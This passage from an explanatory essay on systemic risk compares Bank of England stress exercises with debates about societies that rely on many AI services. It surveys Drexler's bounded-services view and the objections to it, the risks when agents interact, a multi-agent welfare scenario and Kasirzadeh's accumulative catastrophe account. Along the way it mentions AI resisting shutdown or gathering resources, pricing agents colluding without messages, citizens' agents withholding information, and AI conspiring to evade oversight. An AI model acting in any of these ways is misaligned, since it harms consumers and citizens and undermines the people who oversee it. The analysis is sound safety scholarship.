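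Competitors also have good reasons not to show one another their plans. The Bank of England solved this by collecting the plans itself and keeping firms anonymous in its results. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches the scenario phase of the private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) explains that firms in the private markets exercise receive only combined feedback on what the others did, and may then revise their answers. This works because a regulator has legal powers and does not compete with the firms, but most service ecosystems have no such body. A complete map would also be valuable to an attacker, which is a reason to limit who can see it.

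The first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, the governor promises to limit the cost and burden of the second one for firms. Such an exercise is not worth the expense for a fault that one company can find and repair by itself. A cheaper approach is to compare the plans of only those firms that expect help from one another. That would probably have revealed the repo problem, but not the sales of corporate bonds.

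The lessons of such exercises may be vague. The Bank does not regard its results as a forecast, and the Financial Stability Board admits that it is hard to match particular measurements to particular dangers. Supervisors also have limited means of acting on what they learn. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited, even though the EU list includes some of their European subsidiaries. Still, a fund manager who learns that no bank would lend more in a crisis can hold more cash without knowing how likely the crisis is.

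The most serious objection is that a central view may lead firms to make the same mistake instead of different ones. The Bank found that many firms already measure risk in similar ways and rely on recent data, so their limits may loosen together in calm years and tighten together in a crisis. If every firm also prepared for the regulator's scenario, they might become more alike, as in the regulator's dilemma. The Bank reduces this danger by not setting a pass mark, so firms have no single target.

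Rules that follow from the exercise could still push firms in the same direction. The Bank of England has proposed reforms to the gilt repo market, and City AM's *Bond traders* reports traders' warnings that the plans could "concentrate risks". In *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market*, the Bank says it is exploring how more repo loans could pass through clearing houses. A clearing house protects each lender if a borrower collapses, and it can see positions that no single bank can. But it also becomes a hard dependency for everyone who uses it, and an error in its collateral formula would affect the whole market on the same day.

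## Scenarios for societies that rely on many AI services

The Bank of England could ask existing firms how they would act in an imaginary crisis. No society yet relies on AI services for most of its work, so researchers instead write scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how such a society might work or fail. One of their first disagreements is whether advanced AI will come as many services at all.

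### Drexler's case for bounded services

Much early writing about the dangers of advanced AI described a single agent that could do almost anything better than people and pursued its own goals across the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead arrive as a growing collection of services, each of which would do a particular task with limited resources and then stop. Some of the services would build new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

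Drexler's main example is a translation service, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but finishes its job when it returns the text. Gathering resources or avoiding being switched off wouldn't help it finish a translation, though the usual worry about a capable AI is that almost any long-term goal would give it reasons to do both. Drexler thinks better training wouldn't widen the service's aims either, because a service scored on both quality and efficiency loses points for effort spent on anything else.

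He also argues that a collection of services is easier to supervise than one agent. Developers can separate building a service from using it, so customers get a stable, tested product. People can inspect the messages services exchange, even if they can't tell how each service works inside. Rival services can check one another's work. A group of services also need not pursue a single goal, even if each service does.

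These are good reasons to worry less about an AI that seeks power, but they do not address most of the failures in the earlier sections. Amazon's enactors only installed lists of addresses, and the shops' retry software only repeated failed requests. Both did bounded tasks but could still bring down other services. Drexler himself warned that criminals could use AI services, that some services would be addictive, and that services working together might develop risky behaviour nobody intended. He asked for research on how to prevent this.

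### Tasks that do not divide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified system. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot divide many complex tasks into parts that they can specify separately.
2. A system that learns a whole task usually finds a better internal arrangement than people can design.
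3. Companies will tend to use whichever system performs better.
4. Unified systems will therefore replace collections of services whose separate roles people understand.

Ngo supports the first premise with his experience of writing the essay. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He also expected trouble if services did come first. Combining them for new jobs would require an overseer service with broad knowledge and long-running plans, much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. A company whose chief executive could no longer improve on the AI's advice would also have little reason to keep a person in charge.

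The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, compared this argument to Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would come to dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms that ran everything. Most scholars no longer expect that, because size has drawbacks as well as benefits. Firms tend to do a task themselves when it must fit closely with their main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract, and they buy the rest. Hanson expects large AI systems to have a lot of internal structure for similar reasons. But firms stay small partly because managers can only supervise so much, and AI systems may not have the same limit.

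In 2023, Drexler conceded that language models had put broad abilities into a single system, which weakened his earlier claim that such a system would be harder to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents were closer than he had expected. But companies were adapting general models to particular jobs, which suggested to him that general ability makes specialised services easier to build.

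Ngo's first premise also weakens Drexler's argument less than it seems to. If a task cannot be divided, one capable service can do all of it and then stop, as a translator does. The remaining disagreement is about whether very capable services will stay within their bounds, which Ngo thinks gets harder to ensure as each service becomes more powerful.

### One model under many services

Drexler wrote his report just before companies began to build most AI products on foundation models, which are large general models that they adapt to many uses. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, argued that this changes the picture. In his hypothetical example, automating one kind of job from scratch costs $1 trillion. A general model costs $999 billion, but adapting it to each job costs only $1 billion more. Automating ten kinds of job would then cost $10 trillion from scratch and about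 $1 trillion with the general model. The argument continues:

1. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading general model, so most AI services will be adapted versions of a few models.
2. An adapted version may keep the faults of the original.
3. A single fault can therefore appear in services throughout the economy at the same time.

This would be a common-cause failure, and it is plausible because researchers have measured shared errors between models. The second premise is the weakest, because further training can remove some faults, and services also differ in their instructions, their data and the checks around them. Barnett thought the danger was roughly offset because governments could control a small number of developers more easily. A correction to the original model could also reach many services quickly, but so could a faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

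Drexler answers that developers can use training and instructions to make versions of a model differ, then have them check one another. The measured errors suggest that such checks are useful but catch less than their owners would expect. Barnett's argument therefore weakens Drexler's hope that services will correct one another's mistakes, but it has much less effect on his claim that a bounded service has little use for power.

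### Safe services that combine badly

A third objection is that services that are safe individually can still do harm together, even if every service is bounded and none share a model. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists this lack of system-level safety among the main risks of AI agents that work together.

Part of Drexler's reply is that people can easily prevent AI systems from conspiring, because a conspiracy is hard to keep up among systems that have different roles, no memory of past dealings and rewards for exposing one another's errors. But some harmful cooperation needs no messages. Suppose two companies sell electricity through pricing programs that track each other's prices. One program tries a slightly higher price. The other learns that it earns more by matching the increase than by undercutting it, so the first keeps the increase and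 tries another. Customers end up paying more, although the programs never communicated and each did the limited job its owner gave it.

Darius and colleagues cite a simulation by Paudel and Das in which AI programs that set prices for competing charging stations colluded moderately in this way. In the United States, lawsuits have accused RealPage of helping landlords align their rents through software that used shared data. An owner who tested only one pricing program would probably see higher profits and approve the program.

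### Lists of interaction risks

In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the ways AI agents can do harm together into three kinds, according to the agents' incentives. Agents that want the same result may fail to coordinate, agents with opposed aims may fight, and agents may cooperate against everyone else's interests. The researchers also named seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including unequal information and the effects of networks.

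Darius and colleagues grouped 17 risks into seven categories, such as communication failures, early errors that later decisions repeat, and agents that abandon a system they distrust. They acknowledge considerable overlap with the list by Hammond and colleagues, but they focus on harm to large parts of society. Hammond's scheme is more useful for deciding which incentives to change, while Darius's later scheme is more useful for deciding when and where to look for failures. Neither shows how often any of these failures would happen.

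### A welfare office with many agents

The most detailed scenario by Darius and colleagues is about welfare. It starts from a real system, SyRI, which the Dutch government used to flag people for possible benefit fraud. SyRI operated only in poor neighbourhoods, and a court stopped it in 2020. In the scenario, AI agents in several departments decide on applications, and citizens have their own agents that apply on their behalf.

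Suppose a mother applies for housing aid. The housing department's AI agent rates her as high risk, partly because of where she lives, and shares the rating with the agents that handle tax, childcare and unemployment benefits. Each of them treats it as evidence and raises its own rating of her. A busy supervisor who opens her file sees four systems in agreement, although all four ratings come from one doubtful judgement.

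The departments then check high-risk people more often. Suppose 5% of claims contain mistakes in each of two neighbourhoods, but inspectors check 3,000 claims in the first and 1,000 in the second. They find 150 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. If the agents divide each year's checks in proportion to the mistakes found the year before, the first neighbourhood will get three quarters of the checks every year, even though both have the same error rate.

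Residents adjust to the extra scrutiny. Some stop applying, and others use agents that withhold information or choose wording that tends to pass. The departments' agents treat these unusual applications as suspicious. Officials take the drop in applications to mean that need has fallen, and they cut the budget. Eventually many residents refuse to deal with the system. Residents consider it unfair because nobody can explain its decisions, while officials believe that following procedures consistently makes it fair.

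No agent breaks down in this scenario, and each follows its department's aims. The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. SyRI and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, show that automated systems can misjudge many people and damage trust in government. But neither involved agents in different departments passing ratings to one another. Both ended after legal challenges, which suggests that a society can correct such systems, though slowly.

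The example also suggests some simple repairs. If each rating carried a record of its source, the supervisor would see one judgement instead of four. If the agents divided mistakes found by claims checked, they would find an error rate of 5% in both neighbourhoods and could split the checks equally between them.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative account

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. An existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most writers on AI have imagined a decisive catastrophe, caused suddenly by a single, extremely capable system. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path, on which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Each disruption uses up headroom, so society can no longer absorb shocks it once could.

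In her scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Insecure household devices give attackers a way into essential systems. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots begin. People no longer know which messages to believe, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

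This scenario is a weak illustration of the hypothesis because the attack is not modest. Losing power on three continents would be a disaster in any year. A better test would use a smaller shock and explain why the society of 2040 would collapse from it while today's would recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that societies cannot recover from them, and economies largely recovered.

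Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step of such a path does not automatically support the next. The first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation. People also live in many places and conditions, so even a worldwide disaster might not reach everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including too little detail about the social changes they rely on. Kasirzadeh, for example, gives little detail on how unrest within countries leads to wars between them.

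*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes another gradual path, in which people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any collapse, as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lost every realistic way to regain control.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated disruptions lead to a catastrophe that need not be permanent. This version is easier to believe because it has smaller precedents. For example, UK pension funds had borrowed for years before a single rise in interest rates exposed how small their safety margin was. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies watch each sector and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks.

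### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI changes society only as fast as organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which took nearly 40 years. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults and adapt, especially in dangerous work, where rules and caution slow it further. Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

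Their argument depends on how AI reaches its users, not on AI's abilities improving slowly. A company can add an AI assistant to office software that millions of people already have, and some of them will come to depend on it long before their employers reorganise anything. Slow adoption also does not rule out Kasirzadeh's path, on which damage builds up over decades. Slow adoption helps only if institutions restore headroom faster than new dependencies use it up. Regulators raised the reserves of UK pension funds soon after the 2022 crisis, but they have less reason to act when headroom shrinks without causing a crisis.

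Using many different services may also make a society more resilient, since they are unlikely to all fail at once, but this depends on how the services connect. Suppose a benefits agency can use one AI system that is down 1% of the time, or ten services that are each down 1% of the time and fail independently. The ten are more reliable if any one of them can process a claim alone, but if every claim must pass through all ten, the agency will be unable to process claims about 10% of the time.

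| Arrangement | Average share of work stopped | What usually happens in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One system does everything | 1% | All work stops |
| Ten services each handle a tenth of the cases | 1% | A tenth of the work stops |
| Ten services each handle one stage of every case | 9.6% | All work stops |

Drexler expected services with limited goals to fail more gently than one general agent. That is reasonable if the danger is an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Ten services that can replace one another also fail more gracefully than one system. But services that combine specialised skills often form chains in which every service must work, and a chain of ten stops nearly ten times as often as a single system.

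### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step could follow from the one before and no step contradicts another. That is enough to answer the claim that services that are safe alone must be safe together. But it cannot show how likely the path is. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the scenario has a 26% chance of happening. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is 1.6%. Even when one scenario is unlikely, the total risk may not be low, because other paths could lead to the same outcome.

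Added detail can make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Readers of a detailed scenario such as Kasirzadeh's may make the same mistake.

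Observations over the next few years could help more than further detail.

| View | More credible if | Less credible if |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler: bounded services are enough | Companies mostly give AI short, separate jobs and can inspect the messages between services | Companies rely on agents that run for months with broad goals, such as raising profits |
| Ngo: unified systems will win | Single systems keep beating teams of specialised services at the same cost | Teams whose roles people understand match single systems on complex work |
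| Barnett: a few models create a common cause | One fault in a model disrupts several industries on the same day | Services adapted from the same model rarely make the same mistakes |
| Darius and colleagues: interaction creates new risks | Investigators often find harm where every service had passed its own tests | Tests of services together rarely find problems that separate tests missed |
| Kasirzadeh: disruptions accumulate | Societies take longer to recover from similar shocks as they rely more on AI | Recovery times stay the same or fall |
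| Narayanan and Kapoor: adoption is slow and societies adapt | Hospitals and banks adopt AI in stages and can still work without it | They come to depend on it within a year or two and cannot go back |

Recovery time is probably the most useful of these measures for the accumulative view. Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate already look for slower recovery from small disturbances as a sign that a system is close to a critical point. Small disruptions are also much more common than catastrophes, so evidence could build up before a catastrophe happens. But recovery time can be misleading, because better tools may shorten ordinary outages while the worst possible outage becomes more severe.
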